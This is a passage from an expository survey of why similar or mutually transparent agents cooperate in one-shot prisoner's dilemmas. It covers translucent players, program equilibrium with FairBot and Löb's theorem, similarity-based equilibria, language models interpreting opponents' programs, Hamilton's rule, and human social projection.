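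The second condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains the agent itself, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs, and other agents with beliefs about it. If the agent's list of universes omits the actual one and the agent adds it, the addition may change the agent's behaviour and so change the actual universe, which may then be missing from the list again. Meulemans and colleagues describe an idealised predictor that avoids this problem and prove that it exists.

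They illustrate convergence with two identical agents that do not know they are identical. The agents play the small game repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to reward or punish the other. Each starts with some probability that the other is its copy, and assumes that if it is not, its policy is an independent draw from a list of possible policies. An agent cooperates once its probability that the other is its copy exceeds one half, which is again the small game's threshold.

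Suppose the initial probability that the agents are copies is .2. Both agents begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection makes it more likely that they are copies, because an unrelated player would probably have cooperated at least once by then. Once fewer than a quarter of the policies, weighted by their initial probability, would have defected in every round so far, both agents start cooperating and never stop. But if at least a quarter of the policies would defect forever, the agents do too, which is also an equilibrium.

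The record of matching defections is informative only because the agents started with particular beliefs about copies and strangers. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should initially assign a high probability to facing a copy, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This argument carries less weight when an agent already knows something about where its opponent came from.

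An agent that is not embedded can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it does not know the game's structure in advance. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that comes to believe its environment copies its moves, so that its cooperation *causes* the other player's. The belief is false, but the copy matches every move the agent makes, so nothing the agent observes will correct it.

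## What changes if the players can read or partly see each other's decisions?

If each player can see at least part of the other's decision before acting, one player's choice can influence the other's. Defecting may then cause the other player to defect too, so a follower of CDT has a reason to cooperate even if the players don't resemble each other.

Timing also matters here, unlike in the twin case, because a glimpse of one player's plans can change what the other does only if the other hasn't acted yet.

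### Plans that may leak

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) begins with two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, r, and being sued brings a large penalty, p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. A firm may expect its rival not to sue, but think that its own decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the rival would then sue too. In that case, suing gains the firm r and costs it p × ε on average, so it should not sue if p × ε is greater than r. If the penalty is a hundred times the reward, any leak probability above 1 per cent is enough.

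Players are *translucent* if they believe that others may detect a change in their plans and respond to it. Ordinary game theory treats players as opaque, so nobody responds to such a change. Halpern and Pass let a player's beliefs about the others vary with the act she is considering, as Spohn does in his dependency equilibria.

They then ask what translucent players can do if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, and so on without end. A strategy is *minimax dominated* if its highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some other strategy. Their main theorem is that these players can use exactly the strategies that remain after one removes every minimax dominated strategy, then checks the remaining ones again, until there are no more to remove.

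In the small game, cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield as little as 1, so cooperation is not ruled out. Neither is defection, because it can yield 3. The same is true of every prisoner's dilemma, since R exceeds P. If the players also know each other's strategies, each must get at least what she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in the small game. That rules out the outcomes where only one player defects and leaves joint cooperation and joint defection.

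The test is more decisive in some other games. Suppose two players each announce a number from 1 to 3. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any higher number yields at least 1.5, so 1 is ruled out. Once it is, announcing 2 yields at most 2 and announcing 3 yields at least 2.5, so both players must announce 3.

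The mathematics does not require an actual leak. A player may believe anything about what the other would do if she switched, so someone who agrees with Leslie could apply the model to copies in sealed rooms. Halpern and Pass show that if the players assume, with Lewis, that the other's act would stay the same, their conditions allow only the strategies of standard game theory, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defection. The leak matters because it gives a causal reasoner grounds for the belief that supports cooperation.

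### How likely a leak has to be

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, work out when this belief makes cooperation worthwhile. They consider a player who intends to cooperate and thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and then defect.

If she cooperates, she expects a benefit of β × b and pays c. If she defects, she saves c, but she receives b only if he was going to cooperate and fails to notice, which has a probability of β × (1 − α). Cooperating is therefore better when:

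α × β × b > c

In the small game, she should cooperate only if α × β exceeds one half. Suppose she puts β at .8 and α at .7, so the product is .56. She expects 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.48 from defecting. If β falls to .7, the product is .49 and she should defect, because she expects 1.4 points from cooperating and 1.42 from defecting. In Lewis's game, the product has to exceed only .001.

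The condition α × β > c/b is the evidential condition, Δ > c/b, with α × β in place of Δ. The other player cooperates with probability β if she cooperates and β × (1 − α) if she defects, a difference of α × β. A follower of CDT ignores Δ between sealed copies, but she counts α × β because her defection would cause his. In a sealed room α is zero, so she defects.

More players can make cooperation easier to justify. If each dollar contributed to a common pool returns 50 cents to every member of the group, α × β has to exceed one half with three players but only a tenth with eleven, because more people might notice a defection and withhold their own dollar. In price competition, however, each added competitor makes it riskier to keep prices high, because a single firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market.

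Capraro and Halpern try to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where they play through computers and cannot detect each other's decisions. They suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life, in which others often do notice a change of plan. If so, these people are acting on a false causal belief, and their behaviour is not evidence that they reason as EDT recommends.

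The philosopher David Gauthier had already described people as translucent in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), meaning that others can judge their character better than chance but not perfectly. His *constrained maximisers* cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return. Suppose half the players of the small game are constrained maximisers and the rest always defect. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and a defector fools a constrained maximiser 20 per cent of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.3 points and defectors 1.2.

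In Gauthier's model, the other player responds to an agent's lasting disposition, so CDT can recommend that she acquire a cooperative one. But once he has decided to trust her, she would gain a point by defecting, as Ann's successors would after the copying. In Halpern and Pass's model, he may learn her actual decision, so she still has a causal reason to cooperate when she acts.

### Programs that read each other

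A player can make a visible commitment by letting a computer program choose for her. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) proposes a program that reads the text of the other player's program, cooperates if that text matches its own, and otherwise defects. A standard programming trick lets a program reproduce its own text, so it can make this comparison. McAfee had described such a program in 1984, but *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with the general idea and Tennenholtz with developing it formally. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) starts from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read.

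In a *program equilibrium*, neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two copies of Howard's program are an equilibrium in the small game, because each player gets 2, and if one of them submits a different text, the other's program defects and she gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome in which each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. Being able to read each other's programs therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

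A follower of CDT who expects her opponent to submit Howard's program should submit it too, because her program's text is an input to his and affects what it does. In the sealed-room case, by contrast, her copy would receive no sign that she had swapped her program for a defecting one. The players here are also different, since they are the people who design or choose the programs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that these people are in an ordinary strategic situation, so this approach avoids the philosophical dispute about what the programs themselves should do. Ann had to bind both of her successors, but each person here binds only herself, and the other program can detect this and respond.

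But matching text is a poor way to recognise a cooperative partner. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one of two identical programs makes the other defect, even though comments don't change what a program does.

A program could instead include a list of acceptable texts, but this helps only with partners its author anticipated. It could also simulate the other program to predict its choice, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever outputs a choice.

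*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a way to stop the regress by having each program sometimes act without simulating the other. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The chain of simulations ends after about twenty levels on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and each level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. However, a program that always defects can exploit such a program 5 per cent of the time.

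### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids both the regress and the reliance on identical text. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, so joint defection seems as possible as joint cooperation. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate:

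1. Let A be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of A, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates. Both will then cooperate, which makes A true.
3. Step 2 follows from how the programs work, so the formal system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true".
4. According to Löb's theorem, if the system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself.
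5. There is therefore a proof of A, so both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems can too. As long as its formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

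FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would gain a point by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table gives each row program's score in the small game.

| | Against an identical program | Against FairBot | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
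|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Howard's program** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, so two programs of this kind still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into computer-checkable form and settles an open question about two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot, a FairBot with a limited search, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

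Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, and turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices when they meet. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will too, so it cannot be the only one to cooperate. It therefore defects, and CupodBot cooperates. Their texts are almost the same, so comparing texts can make programs look more alike than they are, as well as less alike.

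### Seeing only how similar the policies are

Players rarely have access to each other's entire programs. Such access is also difficult for neural networks to use, since one network would have to take in another at least as large as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues give the players much less information. Each person submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with some random error. The policy then chooses an act based on this number.

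The simplest policies cooperate if the number is no higher than some threshold. Suppose each player's number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a separately drawn random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so neither number exceeds 1 and both players always cooperate.

If one player lowers her threshold to .9, the gap becomes .1. Her policy then cooperates only when her error is at most .8, and her opponent's policy cooperates only when his error is at most .9. She defects 20 per cent of the time, which raises her payoff by .2 × c, but he defects 10 per cent of the time, which lowers it by .1 × b. She loses overall if b is more than twice c. In the small game b is exactly twice c, so she neither gains nor loses. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both thresholds are zero or lower, neither player gains by changing only their own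 threshold.

The model differs from the sealed-room case because a player's choice of policy affects the number her opponent sees. By contrast, in the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues, and in the similarity scores they show to language models, the number stays the same whatever a player decides.

Oesterheld and colleagues' main theorem is that a single number measuring how different the players' policies are can support every outcome that full access to each other's programs can. For any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submit the agreed policies and 1 if either submits anything else. The agreed policies prescribe punishment whenever the value is 1.

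Such a measure may have little to do with similarity. In the small game, it could support an agreement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time. These two different policies would then have to count as alike, and two copies of the first policy as different.

A second theorem excludes such agreements by restricting the measure. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, be lowest for copies, and reveal little about the other's policy when it is high. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff in games such as the small one, where each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. Otherwise, the player who received less could gain by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

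These theorems do not show that learning agents would find a cooperative equilibrium. To test whether they would, Oesterheld and colleagues built a one-shot dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a neural network has to learn. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Two networks took turns adjusting to score as high as possible against each other.

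| | Runs | Average payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pretraining** | 26 | −5.26 | Generally mutual defection |
| **With pretraining** | 28 | −2.77 | Partial cooperation in 26 runs |

Without pretraining, the networks have trouble starting to cooperate. Cooperating only with similar policies helps a network only if the other player already does the same, and a random starting network almost never does. Pretraining solved this by training each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to defect more as it rose.

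The two networks needed deliberate pretraining to start cooperating. They cooperated almost fully by the end of it, then lost some of that cooperation as they competed and adjusted to each other. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a network for a trained opponent that tries to exploit it.

### What the players need to see

Duclaux and colleagues examine when information about the other program makes a difference. In their model, each program receives the probability that it is facing each possible program. They prove that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but acts however she likes, the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means joint defection.

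Even detailed information about a program is useless if it doesn't constrain what the program will do. For example, if a player sees how her opponent's program behaves on a set of test cases, the opponent can submit one that behaves well on those cases and defects in the real game. For the same reason, a certificate that two programs were once identical wouldn't give a causal reasoner grounds to cooperate if either owner could have changed their program since.

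They also measured how much information cooperation needs, using eight programs with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the required confidence was 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the players' information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached it. When programs required certainty, cooperation needed full information.

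The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption, because the outcomes of some match-ups depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. If Duclaux and colleagues assume the opposite answer, full cooperation still appears when the players have a lot of information, but there is no longer a single threshold.

### Program games with language models

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, analysing programs was so unreliable that the top entries ignored their opponents' code. Language models can read code much more flexibly, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs.

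Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was a meaningless string.

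Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other over ten stages, and could read the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that they relied increasingly on the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often settling on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each stage was a ten-round game, so the threat of retaliation could be enough to sustain cooperation. The experiment shows that language models can write and interpret such programs, but it is weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation in a single round.

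*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* is closer to the one-shot case. Its players publish strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. The same reasoning that leads a model to defect when it can't read its opponent's policy leads it to cooperate conditionally when it can. This suggests one-shot defection may depend as much on what the players can see as on how they reason.

CDT predicts the same change, because the other player's policy can respond to the one a player publishes. These results therefore do not show that the models follow EDT or FDT. Strategies written in prose also avoid the fragility of Howard's program, because a trivial difference in wording need not matter. But the players depend on the interpreter to understand both strategies correctly, whereas FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof.

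## How does evolution favour cooperation between similar organisms?

Organisms can evolve to cooperate even if they cannot reason about one another or detect one another's plans. In evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit a strategy instead of choosing one, and payoffs are numbers of offspring. A strategy spreads if the individuals that have it leave more offspring on average than the rest of the population.

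### Meeting one's own kind

Suppose a large population of cooperators and defectors pairs off to play the small game once. If they pair at random, both types are equally likely to meet a cooperator. Defectors then average one more offspring than cooperators, whatever the mixture, and eventually take over.

Assortment, in which individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance, can reverse this. Let x be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and y the probability that a defector's partner does. Cooperators average 2x offspring and defectors 2y + 1, so cooperators do better when x − y is above one half. More generally, if cooperating reduces the cooperator's offspring by c and increases its partner's by b, cooperators do better when (x − y) × b is greater than c. Bergstrom defines x − y as the *index of assortativity* in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters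 and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

Suppose each individual is paired with its own type with probability r, and otherwise with a random member of the population. If q is the proportion of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x = r + (1 − r)q, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability y = (1 − r)q, so x − y = r. The table starts with 10 per cent cooperators.

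| r | x | y | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .10 | .10 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.8% |
| .4 | .46 | .06 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 8.4% |
| .6 | .64 | .04 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 11.6% |

The cooperators' share falls when r is .4 and grows when it is .6, because the threshold in the small game is one half.

### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the condition r × b > c in 1964, where r is how closely related the two individuals are. Early work usually defined r as the chance that two individuals inherited the same copy of a gene from a common ancestor. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, instead define r as x − y. This definition covers assortment from any source, and r runs from −1, when individuals meet only the other type, to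 1, when they meet only their own. They show that the proportion of cooperators changes in each generation by (rb − c) × q(1 − q), divided by the average number of offspring. In the last row of the table, the change is 0.2 × 0.09 / 1.1, or about 1.6 percentage points.

Dividing Hamilton's rule by b gives r > c/b, which is EDT's condition for cooperating with r in place of Δ. Skyrms explained the connection in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). When individuals don't pair at random, a biologist calculating a type's average payoff has to weight each payoff by how common each type is among that type's partners, rather than in the whole population. EDT similarly weights an act's payoffs by their probabilities given that act.

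For full siblings, r is one half. To see why, suppose each individual carries one copy of the relevant gene, inherited from either parent with equal probability. Half the time, two siblings inherit it from the same parent and are the same type. The rest of the time, the second sibling's copy comes from the other parent, who is no more likely to carry the cooperative version than anyone else. The difference x − y is therefore one half, and a gene for helping siblings spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

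The small game is exactly at this threshold. When cooperators are rare, a cooperator has a cooperative sibling half the time and averages one offspring. A defector almost never has a cooperative sibling, but also averages one offspring. Hamilton reached the same result in 1971 with a sibling example using the same costs and benefits. In Lewis's game, where c/b is one thousandth, cooperation between siblings would spread easily.

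When clones meet only their own type, their relatedness (r) is 1. Cooperators then get the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) and defectors get the lower payoff for mutual defection (P), so cooperation spreads in every prisoner's dilemma. As in the game against an exact copy, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### When costs and benefits depend on the partner

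In this simple form, Hamilton's rule assumes that cooperating has the same cost and benefit whatever the partner does. Okasha and Martens also consider games in which two cooperators get a bonus, like two hunters who together can catch prey that neither could catch alone. Suppose the bonus in the small game is 0.8 each and r is one quarter. Cooperators leave more offspring than defectors only if they already make up more than half of the population, and below that proportion they die out. Biologists can keep the formula by redefining b and c as average effects across the population, but those averages change as the mix of cooperators and defectors changes.

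Hamilton suggested in 1971 that such games could be analysed as usual after adding r times the partner's payoff to each individual's own, but this shortcut can give the wrong answer. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, applies it to clones (r = 1) with payoffs of T = 7, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Cooperating with a cooperator becomes worth 3 + 3 = 6, and defecting against one becomes worth 7 + 1 = 8. By this method, defectors should do better than cooperators when most individuals cooperate. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2.

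Alan Grafen proposed a formula in 1979 that avoids this mistake. An act's value is r times its payoff against a partner who does the same, plus 1 − r times its payoff against what the partner actually does. For Skyrms's clones, this makes cooperating worth 3 and defecting worth 2. Okasha and Martens show that the formula correctly predicts the outcome of selection in their games, with or without the bonus. The test for a similarity equilibrium uses the same arithmetic, with σ in place of r.

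### How like comes to meet like

Hamilton wrote in 1975 that it makes no difference why altruists end up together. They might be relatives, they might recognise each other, or a gene that makes them altruistic might also draw them to the same habitat.

Kinship is the most familiar route to cooperation, since many animals grow up among their siblings. Birch's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* begins with a Brazilian ant whose workers close the nest each evening. Some seal the entrance from the outside and die in the cold, which improves their sisters' chances of survival.

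Limited dispersal produces assortment even if animals cannot recognise their relatives. If offspring settle close to where they were born, an animal that helps every neighbour mostly helps its kin. But neighbours also compete for food and space, so helping one relative may harm another.

A simulation shows that local interaction can affect what evolves even where cooperation does not depend on it. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a population that began as 16,384 short programs of random machine code. The programs needed energy to run, and could reproduce by overwriting a partner with their own code. They could also steal a partner's energy, but a fifth of what they took was lost. Stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random. When programs could interact only with their immediate neighbours, they evolved more complex ways of reproducing. If some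 places supplied much more energy than others, the randomly paired populations ended up with simple programs that had little energy, while the local populations kept both energy and complexity.

Jha and colleagues also built a simpler model in which reproduction can create assortment. Partners meet at random, but one copies itself over the other before they interact. Every pair is then either two cooperators or two defectors, so r is 1 and cooperation takes over. Cooperation also won when events happened in another order that did not match the types beforehand, so assortment is not the only explanation for their results.

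Animals can also choose their partners. Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation*, considers voluntary matching when individuals judge one another's type imperfectly. Suppose half the population cooperates, and everyone judges everyone else correctly 90 per cent of the time. If those who look cooperative all pair with one another, the rest have to pair among themselves. A cooperator then has a cooperative partner 82 per cent of the time and a defector 18 per cent of the time. This makes r equal to .64, which is enough for cooperation to spread in the small game. At 80 per cent accuracy, r would be only .36, which is too low.

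With partner choice, r also depends on how common each type is. At 90 per cent accuracy, r exceeds one half only when cooperators make up between about 17 and 83 per cent of the population. This is because many individuals who look cooperative are defectors when cooperators are very rare, and many who look like defectors are cooperators when cooperators are very common. In this example, cooperation therefore cannot start from a few individuals, but once it passes about 17 per cent it spreads until it reaches about 83 per cent.

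### Green beards

Under a *green-beard effect*, a single gene gives its bearers a visible marker and makes them recognise and help others who have it. Richard Dawkins named the effect after an imaginary gene that gives people green beards and makes them kind to others with green beards. As long as the marker is reliable, r for this gene is 1 between two bearers, even if they have no recent common ancestor and share little of the rest of their DNA.

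Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported an example in the red fire ant in 1998. As Wilson explains in another review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, worker ants decapitate queens that have two copies of one version of the gene Gp-9. The workers carry a different combination of versions and probably recognise these queens by smell. Queens with two copies of the other version do not survive either, so only queens with one copy of each remain. The version that the killed queens lack spreads because its carriers harm those without it, rather than helping those with it.

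The yeast gene FLO1 has a more cooperative effect. Smukalla and colleagues reported in 2008 that switching it on in a laboratory strain made the cells clump together, which protected them from ethanol and antimicrobial chemicals. Cells with an active FLO1 gene stuck mainly to one another, even if they were not otherwise closely related.

Green beards are vulnerable to cheats, who have the marker but do not help. Cheats might arise, for example, if a mutation disables the helping behaviour, or if the marker and the behaviour depend on neighbouring genes that become separated. Suppose everyone in a population has a green beard, but 10 per cent are cheats. If they pair at random in the small game, helpers average 1.8 offspring and cheats 2.8. Because everyone has the marker, it no longer brings helpers together, and r is back to zero. The cheats spread until a green beard is almost useless for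 predicting whether its owner will help.

Cheating is harder if a cell or animal cannot produce the marker without also providing the help. In yeast, the surface protein that FLO1 encodes also holds the clump together, so a cell that does not produce it contributes less and sticks less well. In fire ants, Gp-9 belongs to a block of hundreds of genes that ants inherit together, so the marker and the attack are unlikely to separate.

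### Partly selfish, partly Kantian preferences

Selection can also act on preferences instead of directly on behaviour. In a 2013 model by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, individuals inherit preferences and choose whatever best satisfies them, without knowing their partner's preferences. Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would be stable, meaning that a few individuals whose different preferences led them to behave differently could not do better and spread.

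Alger and Weibull found that stable preferences give weight to two payoffs: what the individual gets from an act given what her partner actually does, and what she would get if her partner acted as she does, which is the payoff a Kantian considers. The weight on the second payoff, κ, equals the index of assortativity, and the weight on the first is 1 − κ. Random matching therefore favours purely selfish preferences, and perfect assortment favours the preferences of a full Kantian like Roemer's. If partners are as closely matched as siblings, the two payoffs have equal weight.

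In the small game, if her partner cooperates, someone with these preferences values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3 − 2κ. If her partner defects, she values cooperating at 2κ and defecting at 1. She therefore cooperates when κ is above one half, whatever her partner does. This is Grafen's formula again, but here it describes an individual's motives instead of the success of an inherited act.

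A person with these preferences may behave differently from someone who cares about her partner's payoff. In Skyrms's game between clones, someone who valued her partner's payoff as much as her own would defect against a cooperator, while someone with κ = 1 would cooperate. The two motives lead to the same choices when each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the small game.

### How far the analogy with EDT goes

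Hamilton's rule and EDT share a formula, but the probabilities in it mean different things. In the biological case, x is the proportion of actual cooperators who meet cooperative partners, and y is the proportion of actual defectors who do. Yeast cells do not need to believe that their behaviour is evidence, and nobody has to work out what would follow from an act that an individual is certain not to perform. In EDT, x and y are the probabilities a player would assign to her partner cooperating, given that she herself cooperates (x) or defects (y).

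Evolution is more like EDT than FDT, because a shared preference for a habitat can favour altruism as much as shared ancestry does. A follower of FDT would ignore that kind of correlation.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept Hamilton's rule as an account of which types spread. She can reply much as she does to "why aren't you rich?", that cooperators leave more offspring only because they tend to have better partners. Evolutionary success therefore cannot settle which choice is rational.

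A causal theorist can also explain why cooperation succeeds by pointing to an earlier event. If a mutation makes an organism cooperative before it produces two clones, the mutation causes both clones to cooperate, much as a commitment Ann made before she was copied would bind both of her successors.

### Should biologists model an evolved agent as evidential or causal?

Biologists often predict behaviour by asking what an animal would do if it were rationally pursuing a goal. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. An agent who follows causal decision theory and wants only to have as many offspring as possible would defect against her sibling in any prisoner's dilemma, even though selection can favour cooperation between siblings. The modeller can correct this prediction by changing either how the agent reasons or what she wants.

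Skyrms calculates fitness with Jeffrey's conditional probabilities, which amounts to treating the agent as an evidential reasoner who wants only her own offspring. Okasha and Martens keep the standard analysis, in which the agent holds her partner's strategy fixed, but assume she values her partner's offspring r times as much as her own. Like a player who cares about her copy, she then cooperates when the weight she gives her partner is greater than c/b. Since that weight is r, this is Hamilton's condition.

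| How the agent reasons | What she values | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | Her own offspring | Never |
| Evidentially | Her own offspring | r > c/b |
| Causally | Her own, plus r times her partner's | r > c/b |
| Evidentially | Her own, plus r times her partner's | 2r/(1 + r²) > c/b |

A modeller should make only one of the two changes, because the agent in the last row counts the same correlation twice. That agent would help a sibling at a cost of up to 80 per cent of the benefit, but selection favours helping only when the cost is at most 50 per cent.

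In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens compares two ways of accounting for altruism that give the same totals. The "direct" method counts all of an individual's offspring, including those it owes to its partner's help. *Inclusive fitness*, Hamilton's own method, leaves out the help an individual receives and adds r times the help it gives. The totals agree because, as Skyrms notes, the average cooperator gives other cooperators as much as it gets from them. Martens prefers inclusive fitness, the causal version, arguing that only it clearly separates what an individual causes from what happens to it, as CDT does. That is a good reason to use it when explaining what an act does, but the direct method's predictions are just as accurate.

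Okasha also prefers to adjust the agent's goals. According to Birch, Okasha argues in his 2018 book that most apparent conflicts between evolution and rational choice disappear once the modeller chooses suitable goals, such as helping relatives. But he finds a real conflict in how organisms handle risk. Suppose every member of one type has nine offspring if the summer is good and one if it is bad, with equal odds. Each member of another type has either eight or one, also with equal odds, but independently of the others. The first gamble gives an individual more offspring on average, but the second type grows faster in the long run because it never has a bad year as a group.

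Evolved organisms are harder to describe as pursuing a fixed goal when costs and benefits depend on the partner. Okasha and Martens find that assuming organisms value a partner's offspring at r times their own then gives some wrong predictions, although Grafen's formula still works in their model. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (2020), Paternotte doubts that any one goal would work for social behaviour in general. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2019), Martens later questioned whether inclusive fitness is the right measure of what organisms seem to pursue.

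The evidential and causal models also make different predictions when an animal can see what its partner has done. Suppose a cooperator sees her brother defect before she acts, and helping him would give him three more offspring and leave her with one fewer. A causal agent who always values his offspring at half her own would still help. An evidential agent would not, because she already knows his choice and hers gives no further evidence about it. If a single gene fully determines who cooperates, a brother who defects does not carry the gene, as Skyrms remarks about Hamilton's sibling example. Helping him does nothing to spread it, so selection would favour cooperators who withhold help from defecting brothers, as the evidential model predicts. The causal model can give the same answer only if the agent stops valuing her brother's offspring once she sees him defect.

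## Do people cooperate more with those who resemble them?

People tend to cooperate more with partners who seem similar to them. They also cooperate more often before they learn a partner's choice than after. Both findings would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence of the partner's. But people also like those who resemble them, expect favours in return and feel that they belong to the same group, and few experiments separate these reasons for cooperating.

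### Hofstadter's friends

Hofstadter expected most of the twenty friends he wrote to in 1983 to reason as he did and cooperate. In each pairing, a player earned $5 for defecting alone, $3 if both cooperated, $1 if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Instead, fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

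The players' reasons are more informative than the totals. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over the decision, but defected because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Several cooperators also didn't infer the others' choices from their own. Charles Brenner was protecting his reputation, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Dan Dennett said he would feel better about getting $3 by cooperating than $10 by defecting.

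Scott Buresh used himself as evidence of how the others would play. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and inferred that six or seven players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He treated that number as fixed, calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. As in the tickle defence, he took his inclination as evidence about the others but thought his final choice would provide no more.

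Hofstadter had no comparison group of strangers, so his trial cannot show whether the friends' similarity made any difference.

### Projecting one's own choice onto others

In psychology, *social projection* is the tendency to expect others to think or act as one does. Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, argues that it can explain cooperation between selfish people. A player who is unsure what the other will do expects that he will probably cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She then chooses the act with the higher expected payoff, as EDT recommends. People project more strongly onto members of their own group than onto outsiders, so on this account they could favour their own group without caring more about it.

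The philosopher Jon Elster dismissed such reasoning as magical, because "the tail believes it can wag the dog". Krueger replies that a player can treat her choice as a sign of what others will do without believing that she influences them. He points out that any one person is more likely to choose with the majority than with the minority.

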